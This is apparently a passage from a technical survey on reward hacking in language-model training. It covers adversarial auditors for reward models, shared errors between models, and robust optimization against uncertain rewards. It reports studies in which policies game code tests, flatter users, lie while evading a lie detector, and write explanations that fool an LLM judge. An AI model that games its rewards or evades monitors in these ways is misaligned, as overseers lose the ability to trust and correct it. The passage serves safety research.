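Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy (defined here as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), 72% of the increase in length and 39% of the increase in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues, whose own detector did better, attribute the remaining hacking to biases that both reward models learned from the same training data. They did not measure these shared errors directly, but Adv-RM's small advantage over simple averaging fits their explanation. Adv-RM still helped with familiar biases, perhaps because two models rarely have them to exactly the same degree.

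### Choosing a different second model

An obvious remedy is to take the second model from another developer or model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight language models that judged whether statements were true. If the two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false statement at the rate

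p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When the researchers read each model's judgement from its internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the shared error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The small change follows from the formula. If both models accept 20% of false statements, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false statements that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. The second model's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

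But better models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This share rose with the accuracy of both models and was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company.

Consistency checks can detect some errors that two models share, without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because the check can't distinguish two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right. It also can't be used on most open-ended responses,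 because they have no such opposite.

### When the attack stops working

The attack failed after two rounds, which shows that retraining removed the errors this attacker could find with its starting model, training method and second model. A failed attack gives no upper bound on the errors that remain. The attack could also have failed because the target and the second model now make the same mistakes. The longer policy training is separate evidence that the repair helped, because those policies were trained only on the target's score, not on its disagreement with the second model.

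Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired models against standard attacks. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments with reward models and search systems, training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Training against several kinds worked better and reduced reward hacking in policy training. They also found that a model can seem more robust than it is when the attacker's search budget is too small, so they allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each.

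Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, extended the search beyond readable text. Their attacker uses only the target's score and needs no second model to decide which outputs are bad, because people can recognize them as meaningless. Against the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, outputs from two versions of the attack outscored GPT-5's answers 97.6% and 100% of the time. Random text never did, so the high scores came from the search rather than a general tendency to reward unfamiliar input. In one version, the outputs scored below the average GPT-5 answer when cut to seven-eighths of their length, so a test limited to slightly shorter responses would have missed the failure.

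These attacks show that an auditor can be reliable on readable responses and still have very large errors elsewhere in Π. They do not show that Adv-RM's repair fails, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a model trained with it. The attacker also had no KL penalty, and a policy that must stay close to normal language would be unlikely to produce the text these attacks found.

Some methods label an output according to how they created it, instead of using a second model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a two-player game in which a generator tries to turn a correct reasoning step into an incorrect one that the reward model accepts. If the change really makes the step wrong, errors shared between two reward models no longer matter. The method needs correct steps to start from and covers only the mistakes that the generator can introduce. *Teach a Reward Model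 to Correct Itself* (2025) instead uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search for its failures. These include good responses that score too low, which Adv-RM does not search for because its attacker must beat the average score.

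## Training a separate detector as the auditor

Adv-RM repairs a reward model by retraining it. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which Beigi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate network to detect responses that exploit it. In the first stage, an attacker and this detector train against each other. In the second, developers freeze the detector and use its output to reduce the reward for suspicious responses while they train the final policy. ARA greatly reduces familiar kinds of reward hacking, but it does not bound the remaining errors, and the detector can no longer adapt while the final policy trains against it.

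### Reading the reward model's activations

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers called activations, which its last layer combines into one score. Combining them discards most of the information. Suppose the score is h₁ + h₂, where h₁ responds to sound reasoning and h₂ to a confident tone. A response with activations (3, 1) and one with (1, 3) both score 4, but a detector that takes both activations as input can tell them apart.

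One way to use the activations needs no examples of hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a response lies from ordinary ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the response's activation vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The distance is measured in standard deviations from the mean. A shift of 10 along a direction where ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 10 counts as 1, while the same shift along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as 20. Hacked responses consistently had much larger distances than normal ones. This reward model was trained to keep only information relevant to preferences, so the result may not hold for other reward models. The distance also can't distinguish an unusually good response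 from an unusually bad one.

ARA's auditor is a classifier trained on examples of genuine and exploitative responses. It takes 4,096 activations as input and outputs a(x, y), the estimated probability that a response is genuine. The first version of the paper tested it on 500 responses of each kind, all with high learned rewards. The average rewards were almost equal, at 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, but the auditor's average outputs were 0.82 and 0.19. GPT-4, given only the text, produced averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

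The auditor still cannot distinguish between two responses that produce the same activations. If the reward model does not represent the difference between a correct citation and an invented one, the auditor has the same problem as in the earlier example with outputs A and C.

### Attacker against auditor

The reward model stays frozen throughout. The attacker, which the paper calls the Hacker, is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to score highly without being detected. Its objective has this form:

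maximize E[R̂(x, y) + λ · e(a(x, y))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The evasion bonus e rises with the auditor's confidence that the response is genuine. Beigi and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and β to 0.1. Unlike Adv-RM's attacker, their attacker has no second estimate of quality and looks for high-scoring responses that seem genuine.

The auditor learns to separate responses that people preferred from the attacker's outputs, using the standard loss for a classifier:

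minimize −E_preferred[log a(x, y)] − E_attacker[log(1 − a(x, y))]

An attacker's output that gets a confidence of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds 0.1. If p₊ is how often a pattern of activations occurs among the preferred responses and p_H how often it occurs among the attacker's, the auditor's best response is

a = p₊ / (p₊ + p_H)

A kind of answer that makes up 2% of the preferred responses and 18% of the attacker's gets a confidence of 0.1. An excellent kind of answer with the same frequencies would also get 0.1, because the calculation does not include quality. The choice of negative examples therefore matters. If too many of the attacker's good answers count as hacks, the auditor learns to penalize whatever the attacker does often. If the attacker reproduced the preferred responses exactly, the confidence would be 0.5 everywhere and the auditor would be useless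 as a detector. The reward term in the attacker's objective makes this less likely by favouring responses that score higher than the preferred ones.

Two networks that train against each other can easily go round in circles, so Beigi and colleagues add several stabilizers:

- **Gated updates.** After 200 warm-up steps, the attacker gets five updates for each one the auditor gets. An evasion threshold of 0.5 ties the auditor's training to outputs that get past it, so it does not keep training on exploits it already catches.
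- **A replay buffer.** The auditor also trains on up to 1,000 stored outputs. Without them it could forget an old exploit once the attacker had moved on, and the attacker could return to it.
- **A slowly moving target.** A second copy of the auditor moves 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update, so it takes about 138 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed set of weights. This gives the attacker a steadier opponent.

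### Multiplying the reward by the auditor's confidence

In the second stage, the auditor is fixed and a new policy trains on the gated reward

R̂(x, y) · a(x, y)^γ

where γ sets the severity. With γ = 0, this is ordinary training. Beigi and colleagues use γ = 2 for sycophancy and length and γ = 3 for code. With γ = 2, a response with a confidence of 0.82 keeps 67% of its reward, while one with a confidence of 0.19 keeps less than 4%.

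Other systems also multiply rewards in this way. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a learned world model, multiplies the reward R by (1 − αH), where H is a detector's estimate of how much the world model is hallucinating and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) trains a language model to correct its own false claims, and multiplies a detector's score by ratings of whether the correction is legible and on topic. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product, so the language model cannot make up for a false correction by writing it well.

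Multiplication can favour exploits when the reward model is trained on comparisons, because its scores have no natural zero and can be negative. Suppose a genuine response and an exploit both score −2, with confidences of 0.82 and 0.19. The gate changes these scores to −1.34 and −0.07, so the exploit ranks higher. Scores between 0 and 1 avoid this reversal, and subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying would avoid it on any scale.

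The gate also leaves the policy with an incentive to evade the auditor. Take a genuine response with a score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.82, and an exploit with a score of 0.95. With γ = 2, the exploit earns more if its confidence exceeds

0.82 · (0.8/0.95)^(1/2) = 0.75

Raising γ to 8 moves this threshold only to 0.80. No severity can move it above 0.82, because as γ grows, the ranking depends almost entirely on the auditor's confidence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues more generally that a reward combined with a monitor is still one imperfect reward, which the policy maximizes like any other.

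### Results on three tasks

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on sycophancy, length and the gaming of code tests, with three language models. In the code task, the policy can see some of the tests and can pass them by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the checks. Results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the tasks were:

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
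| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Single reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 18.4% |

ARA prevented 93% of the increase in sycophancy and 73% of the increase in code gaming, compared with 60% and 39% for Adv-RM. Adv-RM's retrained reward model must fit both ordinary preferences and adversarial pairs with the same score, while a separate detector can use features of the activations that do not affect the score. The comparison does not isolate the effect of using a separate detector, because the two methods also use different attackers.

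ARA's policies hacked less without becoming less useful. In the first version of the paper, which used Llama-2-7B, ARA reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 38.4%, and helpfulness was 77.2%, compared with 76.8% under ordinary training. A stronger KL penalty reduced sycophancy only to 58.3% and lowered helpfulness to 68.2%. On code, gaming fell from 61.3% to 19.6%, while the share of problems solved on hidden tests rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.8%. This suggests that the policy shifted partly from gaming to solving problems once gaming was no longer rewarded.

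Usefulness rose with gating severity up to γ = 2 for sycophancy and length and γ = 3 for code, then declined. The auditor needed more capacity for subtler exploits. Its performance levelled off at 25 million parameters for length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code.

### Transfer between kinds of hacking

An auditor is most useful if it also catches exploits that its training did not include. The first version of the paper tested this by training the auditor on one task and using it to gate the reward on another:

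| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length exploits also worked well on the other, and the two kinds of exploit occupied nearly the same region of the reward model's activations. Code exploits formed a separate cluster. An auditor trained on sycophancy prevented only 23% of the increase in code gaming, and one trained on length prevented 17%.

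Hacking also spread between tasks. When an attacker was trained only to game code tests, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7% without any reward for it. A policy can therefore start hacking in an area where nobody trained the auditor. Training on all three tasks largely solves the problem for those tasks, with slightly worse results on each, but developers would have to know which kinds of hacking to include.

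### How ARA differs from the formal game

The formal game has one payoff, but ARA gives the players objectives that are not exact opposites. The attacker gains when a slowly updated copy of the auditor scores the attacker's latest outputs as trustworthy, while the auditor minimizes its classification errors on a mixture of new and old outputs. The attacker's objective also includes the learned reward R̂, but this term does not cause the mismatch, because the auditor cannot change R̂ and adding the same term to its loss would not affect its choices. Since the objectives differ in the part that both players influence, the minimax theorem does not apply, and no single value describes the result of best play.

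Even an exactly zero-sum version would have the wrong payoff for the 2ε guarantee, because neither objective contains the true reward. The auditor's loss measures how well it separates two sources of text, but the guarantee depends on the largest gap between the true reward and the gated reward. That gap can be wide even when the detector works well. For example, a genuine response whose true and learned rewards are both 0.8 gets a gated reward of 0.54 at a confidence of 0.82.

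Even when an auditor's average error rate is low, a policy can gain reward by switching to the exploits it misses. Beigi and colleagues put their auditor's errors at about 4% to 9%. If it misses that share of a policy's exploits, switching to only the missed ones produces a KL divergence of 2.4 to 3.2 nats from the policy's earlier mix of exploits. At ARA's second-stage KL penalty of 0.05, this lowers the reward by 0.12 to 0.16 points. In the example above, an exploit with a score of 0.95 gains 0.57 points if its confidence rises from 0.19 to 0.8. The policy would therefore come out ahead if it could find the missed exploits.

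### Is a frozen auditor strong enough?

The argument for freezing the auditor is that it has already faced a stronger opponent than the final policy. The attacker was trained specifically to exploit the reward and avoid detection, whereas the final policy is trained to do the task.

Like the attacker, the final policy can gain reward by evading the auditor, because maximizing R̂ · a^γ rewards high confidence. The final policy is also less restricted, with a KL penalty of 0.05 compared with the attacker's 0.1. At the optimum, a lead of 0.1 points in total reward multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7 for the attacker and by 7.4 for the final policy. The auditor also has to stop adapting when optimization of the final policy begins.

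ARA's results are mixed on this point. Sycophancy ended only 2.3 percentage points above the starting model's rate, but code gaming ended 14.6 points above it. Some exploits therefore still earned reward in the second stage, even though the auditor had trained against an attacker in the first. A more direct test would be to train several new attackers against the frozen auditor and measure how often they succeed.

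*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a fixed lie detector to help label responses, then trained a reward model and a policy on the labels. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught a random share t of lies, lying would score 2 − 3t on average, so honesty would score higher whenever t exceeded one third. The detectors caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, yet some policies still lied more than 85% of the time while evading the detector, which suggests that they found the particular lies it missed. Policies became honest when the detection rate was high or the KL penalty was strong. Training on a fixed set of responses also helped, keeping deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the policy had little opportunity to explore.

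In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the model could pass by overwriting the tests. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors worked well, because hacking earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Real monitors did worse, even when their accuracy before training was similar or better, and most runs still ended in hacking. When the monitor was a language model judge, the policy learned to add explanations after the code, and the share of hacks with these explanations rose from 5% to 29%. The judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. An auditor's error rate before the second stage is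 therefore weak evidence about its error rate afterwards.

ARA does block one form of evasion. Wong and colleagues also tested probes, small classifiers that read the policy's own activations, and training changed these activations until the probes no longer recognized hacking. ARA's auditor reads a frozen reward model instead, so the score of a given response never changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of a detector's penalty into two terms. One changes which responses the policy produces, and the other changes the score of a fixed response. Freezing the model that the detector reads removes the second term, but the policy can still choose different text. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the policies did this first, and their activations began to change only after hacking had become dominant.

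Continuing to update the detector is not clearly better. When Fel and colleagues trained language models to avoid harmful responses, a detector on a frozen copy of the initial model led to less harm than the continuously updated probes they tested, at the same level of usefulness.

The best evidence for freezing the monitor comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They built a monitor for GPT-OSS-20B from synthetic examples of hacking and honest solutions, before reinforcement learning had made the model hack. They then trained the model with penalties on flagged tokens and gave heavily flagged responses no reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps across three random seeds, and the model solved more problems honestly than it did without the monitor. A simpler linear probe suppressed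 hacking about as well. The monitor still detected nearly all known hacks at the end of training. When the researchers instead let gradients flow through the monitor, it no longer flagged the same hacks by step 720.

This result shows that a fixed detector can work without being trained against an attacker. The environment had three known kinds of exploit, and the synthetic examples covered all of them. ARA's attacker could be more useful where developers cannot list the exploits in advance. Wong and colleagues provide some support for training on discovered exploits. They trained probes on outputs from three unmonitored runs, and the probes suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the policy's activations still shifted away from the probe, so the suppression might not have lasted through longer training.

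Prasad and colleagues also found that when they trained Gemma-3-12B for 360 steps with detectors that read a frozen copy of the model, it learned to correct false claims instead of fooling the detectors. They think correcting claims was easier to learn in this case, but say further optimization could change this.

These experiments support using a frozen auditor, but not the argument that an auditor is safe once it has withstood one attacker. The outcome depends on whether it is easier for the final policy to find a response the auditor fails to flag than to do the task. This may explain why ARA did better on sycophancy than on code, where altering a test can be much easier than solving a hard problem.

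### Errors in the preference data

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA cannot detect exploits that reflect errors in the preference data. The auditor treats preferred responses as genuine, so if annotators often preferred flattering responses, these become positive examples. Suppose flattering responses make up 20% of the preferred responses and 30% of the attacker's. The auditor's best response is then a confidence of 0.4. If they made up only 1% of the preferred responses, the confidence would be 0.03. With γ = 2, a flattering response keeps 16% of its reward in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

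A stronger attacker does not solve this problem. If it flattered less often to avoid detection, the auditor's confidence in flattering answers would rise. If it flattered more often, that confidence would fall, but the auditor would penalize honest answers just as much if the attacker overused them to the same extent. The preference data is the standard of quality for both players, so correcting it requires labels from another source. Hidden tests can provide these labels for code, but open-ended answers would need more careful human judgements than those used to train the reward model.

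## Robust Markov decision processes with an uncertain reward

The auditors described so far try to remove a reward's errors before a policy can exploit them. Developers can also accept that the reward contains errors and look for a policy that does well anyway. Research on robust Markov decision processes takes this approach. The policy becomes the defender instead of the attacker, and an adversary chooses the worst reward for it from an uncertainty set, which contains every reward the developers consider plausible.

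### Training against the worst plausible reward

Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out the standard form of the problem in 2005. The developers do not know the transition probabilities P or the reward R exactly, but they know that both lie in an uncertainty set 𝓤. They want the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over (P, R) in 𝓤 of V_π(P, R)

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) describes a robust Markov decision process as a zero-sum game against Nature. Solving it can be NP-hard in general, but it takes polynomial time when the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that Nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in the others.

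In the reward-only case, which includes text generation, the developers know the transitions and only R is uncertain. The problem becomes

max over π of min over R in 𝓤 of V_π(R)

Suppose the data leaves two rewards plausible for a prompt with two possible outputs. Under R₁, output A is worth 1 and output B is worth 0. Under R₂, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.5. A policy that always gives the same output may earn nothing. A policy that gives A one third of the time earns 1/3 under either reward, and no other policy guarantees as much.

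If the true reward belongs to 𝓤, the robust policy earns at least its worst-case return over 𝓤. This condition is hard to verify, because nothing in the training run would show that the true reward lies outside the set. A larger set is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also gives the adversary more choices, which lowers the guaranteed return.

### The least favourable reward

If the adversary has to commit first, the problem is

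min over R in 𝓤 of max over π of V_π(R)

In the example, an adversary that must announce R₁ or R₂ first chooses R₂, and the policy earns 0.5 by always giving B, more than the 1/3 it can guarantee when it commits first. The order stops mattering if the adversary may also choose weighted averages of the two rewards. With weight t on R₁, A is worth t and B is worth 0.5(1 − t). The adversary does best at t = 1/3, where both outputs are worth 1/3. By the minimax theorem, the two orders give the same value whenever 𝓤 is convex and compact and Π contains every randomized policy, because the average reward is then linear in each player's choice.

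The reward that solves the second problem is the least favourable reward. An auditor who can choose only from 𝓤 and wants to minimise the most any policy can gain would pick this reward, which links this game to the one between attacker and auditor. The pessimistic auditor of Xu and colleagues solves a problem of this kind, but it measures scores relative to a reference policy and uses a penalty for poor fit to the preferences instead of a fixed set. The robust policy is a best response to the least favourable reward.

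The reverse does not hold, because a policy can maximize the least favourable reward and still do badly under another reward. In the example, A and B both score 1/3 under the least favourable reward, so a policy that always gives A also maximizes it, but that policy earns nothing if R₂ is true. The result therefore certifies only the policy that gives A a third of the time, not other policies trained on the same reward. The 2ε bound, by contrast, covers every policy in Π that maximizes the learned reward. Developers who train a policy further after certifying it have to compute its worst case again.

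The robust policy's guarantee holds even if the reward set 𝓤 is not convex. For a fixed policy, the return under a weighted average of rewards is never lower than the return under the worst of them, so adding such averages to 𝓤 leaves the guarantee unchanged. Convexity matters only for the adversary, because the least favourable reward may be an average that nobody considered plausible by itself.

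### Penalties as adversaries

Derman and colleagues prove that a reward-only robust problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the policy. Let 𝓔 be the set of errors that the adversary may add to the learned reward R̂. For a single prompt,

min over e in 𝓔 of V_π(R̂ + e) = V_π(R̂) − max over e in 𝓔 of V_π(−e)

The last term depends on the policy and the set but not on R̂, so it acts as a penalty whose form depends on the shape of the set. If the adversary may change each score independently by up to α, it lowers every score by α. Every policy then loses the same amount, so the robust policy is the one that maximizes R̂.

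A limit on the total error instead favours policies that spread their probability over several outputs. If the squared changes may add up to at most α², the penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. For example, if two outputs have scores of 1 and 0.9 and α is 0.5, always giving the first output guarantees only 0.5. Tossing a coin between them guarantees 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.60.

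The equivalence also saves computation, because training no longer has to solve for the adversary's choice at every step. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) evaluated a policy on a grid of 25 squares with both the penalty and the standard robust method in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of the work. The results agreed, but the penalty took 0.02 seconds and the standard method took 54.8. This test also included uncertain transitions, which need a second penalty that depends on the value of each state.

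Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which adversary corresponds to the KL penalty. It lowers the score of each output y by Δ(y), where a negative Δ raises the score, and must satisfy

sum over y of π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

Here β is the weight on the KL penalty, as before. The adversary's best choice against a policy π is

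Δ(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The attacker lowers the scores of outputs that the policy produces more often than the reference policy does, and raises the others. This reduces the policy's average reward by β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the penalized objective equals the worst-case reward.

Suppose two outputs have learned rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
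|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 |
| Probability under the best penalized policy | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Change made by the adversary | −0.380 | +0.620 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.620 | 0.620 |

The policy's average learned reward is 0.731 and its KL divergence is 0.111 nats, so the penalized value is also 0.620. The adversary has made both outputs equally good, so the policy can't gain by changing its probabilities. As with A and B, the least favourable reward gives no training signal, although the policy that goes with it has a guarantee.

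Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a grid world where an agent collects a reward near water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards the goal and raises it for stepping towards the water until all moves are equally attractive. A stronger penalty protects against a stronger adversary but lowers the guaranteed value. The moves become equally attractive only for the optimal penalized policy. A policy that has not finished training still has a worst-case reward, but it could improve by shifting probability between actions.

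The constraint allows fewer errors than it might seem to, because the adversary has to make up for every reduction with an increase elsewhere. A reward model can overrate some outputs without underrating any. If output 1 is really worth 0.5 and output 2 is worth 1.1, the sum is 0.99, so this reward is in the set, and the policy earns 0.66, which is above the guaranteed 0.620. If both outputs are really worth 0, the only error is overrating output 1, but the sum is 1.86, so the true reward is outside the set and the policy earns nothing.

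A correction term extends the guarantee to such errors. Lowering all the learned scores by a large enough constant brings the true reward into the set, which gives

V_π(R) ≥ V_π(R̂) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp((R̂ − R)/β)]

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's outputs. When both outputs are worthless, the last term is 0.620 and the guarantee falls to 0, which is what the policy actually earns.

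The formula shows how much a KL penalty protects against rare, badly overrated outputs. Suppose a reward model assigns a score of 1 to some worthless outputs and scores everything else correctly. With β = 0.1, the correction is 0.002 if the reference policy produces these outputs once in a million responses, and 0.31 if it produces them once in a thousand.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The correction term is useful only if the reference policy rarely produces very large errors. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the term equals σ²/(2β). With the β that gives the tightest bound, a policy's average over-scoring is at most σ√(2 · KL), which is 2σ for a policy 2 nats from the reference policy.

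Heavy-tailed errors make the average in the correction term infinite for every β. The adversary's set then excludes the true reward, however strong the KL penalty. This restates the objection of Kwa and colleagues, who proved that with heavy tails some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true reward can be no higher than the reference policy's.

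They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward of the best penalized policy without limit. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. The share falls to a quarter if the error's variance is three times that of the true reward.

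The difference between light and heavy tails does not depend on the KL penalty. Suppose a developer accepts only outputs that score above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. When the errors have heavier tails than the true reward, almost every output that passes a high enough threshold has a large error, and the average true reward of the accepted outputs returns to what it was without selection. When the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, that average rises without limit. These results also assume that error and true reward are independent.

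It is less clear whether this happens in practice. Policies other than the harmful ones Kwa and colleagues construct also have high penalized reward, and they think ordinary training would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Their informal argument is that once rare hacks supply most of the reward, a policy can give worse ordinary answers and still earn more reward if this frees some divergence for more extreme hacks.

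Their measurements mostly suggest light tails. Besides the Llama texts mentioned earlier, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The rewards from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normal, but those from Starling were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the better guide because they are closer to what a policy produces. However, the researchers measured the distribution of rewards, not errors. They also acknowledge that error and true reward are probably not independent in practice, which weakens the positive result.

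### Pessimism about particular outputs

A KL penalty treats two outputs alike if the reference policy produces them equally often, even when people have compared one of them a hundred times and never seen the other. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* states the broader principle of behaving as though the world were "plausibly worse than you observed it to be". It distinguishes proximal methods, which keep the policy close to the one that produced the data, from uncertainty-aware methods, which lower the estimated value wherever data is sparse. It treats proximal methods as a trivial special case of uncertainty-aware ones.

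With preference data, the uncertainty set can contain every reward that fits the comparisons reasonably well. Suppose people preferred a response to a fixed alternative in 80 of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best estimate of the response's reward lead over the alternative is 1.39 points. A 95% interval based on the likelihood starts at about 0.92, which is the value a pessimistic auditor would use. If the response had won 8 of 10 comparisons instead, the estimate would be the same but the interval would start near zero. If nobody had compared the response with anything, the data would set no lower limit.

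Gupta and colleagues apply this principle to whole preference models in the game described earlier, where the opponent chooses the least favourable preferences that the data allows. Their guarantee again applies to the policy, and it fails if the annotators' recorded choices are systematically wrong.

Computing the full set is difficult for a large reward model, so some methods estimate the uncertainty in each response's reward separately. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary responses from the policy to predict the activations inside a frozen reward model. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it has seen. They subtract its prediction error, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward, then choose the response with the highest adjusted reward out of N.

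The researchers trained the predictor on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested it on two other sets of reasoning problems as well. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers with N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

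On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then declined as N grew. The penalty prevented most of that decline and raised the peak to 82.6%. But choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets, so much of the benefit came from avoiding strange responses. The reward model's activations also mattered, since predicting a random network's output instead gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K at N = 512.

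Yu and colleagues prove that the method improves on ordinary selection in a simplified linear setting. For language models, they don't show that the prediction error exceeds the reward's actual error, so the corrected score is not a proven lower bound. A fluent wrong answer that resembles the training responses would have a small prediction error even if the reward model badly overrated it.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

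Developers who write a reward by hand may have no preference data from which to build an uncertainty set, but they usually have reason to think that this proxy reward works for ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this by calling a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The paper defines reward hacking as the case where optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns.

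In the traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars behave like human drivers. The correlation disappears when an optimized policy makes some cars block the on-ramp so that others can drive fast. The definition by correlation includes this proxy, but a definition that limits the error on every state would exclude it, because the error can be very large when cars block the on-ramp. The definition by correlation also excludes a proxy such as −R, which would lower the true reward if optimized but was never a reasonable measure of it.

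Laidlaw and colleagues use this definition to derive a training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It penalizes changes in the occupancy measure μ_π, which gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. Two policies can take similar actions at each step and still end up in very different states, and a penalty on actions alone may miss this. The method maximizes

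V_π(R̂) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), where χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) = sum over (s, a) of μ_π(s, a)²/μ_ref(s, a) − 1

The weight λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, so the penalty is zero when the proxy is perfect (r = 1). When the policy gives a single response to a prompt, the occupancy measure is the probability of each response.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy concentrates on rare outputs. The policy from the earlier example, which produces one-in-a-million outputs 41% of the time at a KL divergence of 5 nats, has a √χ² of about 410. Compared with the reference policy, a policy's average over-scoring can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the errors, so a χ² limit is effective whenever that standard deviation is finite, as it is for many heavy-tailed errors.

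For example, suppose the reference policy produces an output over-scored by more than t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces an output over-scored by more than a million once in 100,000 responses gains at least 10 points of undeserved reward on average. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats, but its √χ² is about 10,000.

The χ² divergence does not solve the problem of sparse preference data. The single-sample failure that *Sail into the Headwind* proves also affects χPO, a preference-training method that uses this divergence. ORPO's guarantee assumes a proxy whose correlation is known, and an unlucky comparison can invalidate that assumption.

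### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO optimizes one proxy with a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead lets an adversary choose the true reward from all those that have correlation r with the proxy, and trains the policy for the worst one. The adversary's best choice has a closed form.

The result is easiest to derive after rescaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let G be the policy's average proxy reward on this scale, which is also its gain over the reference policy. Any true reward with correlation r then has the form

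R = r · R̂ + √(1 − r²) · W

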